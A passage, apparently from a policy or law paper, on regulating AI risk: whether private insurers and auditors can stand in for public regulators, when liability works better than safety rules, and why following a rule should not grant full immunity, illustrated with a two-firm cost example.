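A third group fears that private insurers and auditors will replace public regulators. Schwarcz and Wolff's doubts about cyber insurance support this fear, as does the NRC's plan to inspect less because the industry polices itself. ARI would let approved private assurers take over some checks as a market develops, but the government would keep the power to act when they fail. Insurers may start asking questions sooner than a new agency could, which is a reason to use them early. But an insurer that limits its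 exposure to a few hundred million dollars has little reason to study a trillion-dollar disaster.

The choice between liability and safety rules depends largely on the size of the harm. If a developer can pay for the harm and victims can prove their case, liability makes use of what the developer knows and requires little from the government. Otherwise, the threat of damages is weaker, and the government has to rely more on safety rules.

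ARI and Viscusi and Zeckhauser disagree about how far to trust regulators, but neither would give a firm immunity just for following the rules. In the example with two firms, if obeying the $13.9 million rule were a complete defence, the more dangerous firm would cut its safety spending from $43.9 million to $13.9 million, and the average yearly cost to society would rise from $58.9 million to $113.9 million per firm.
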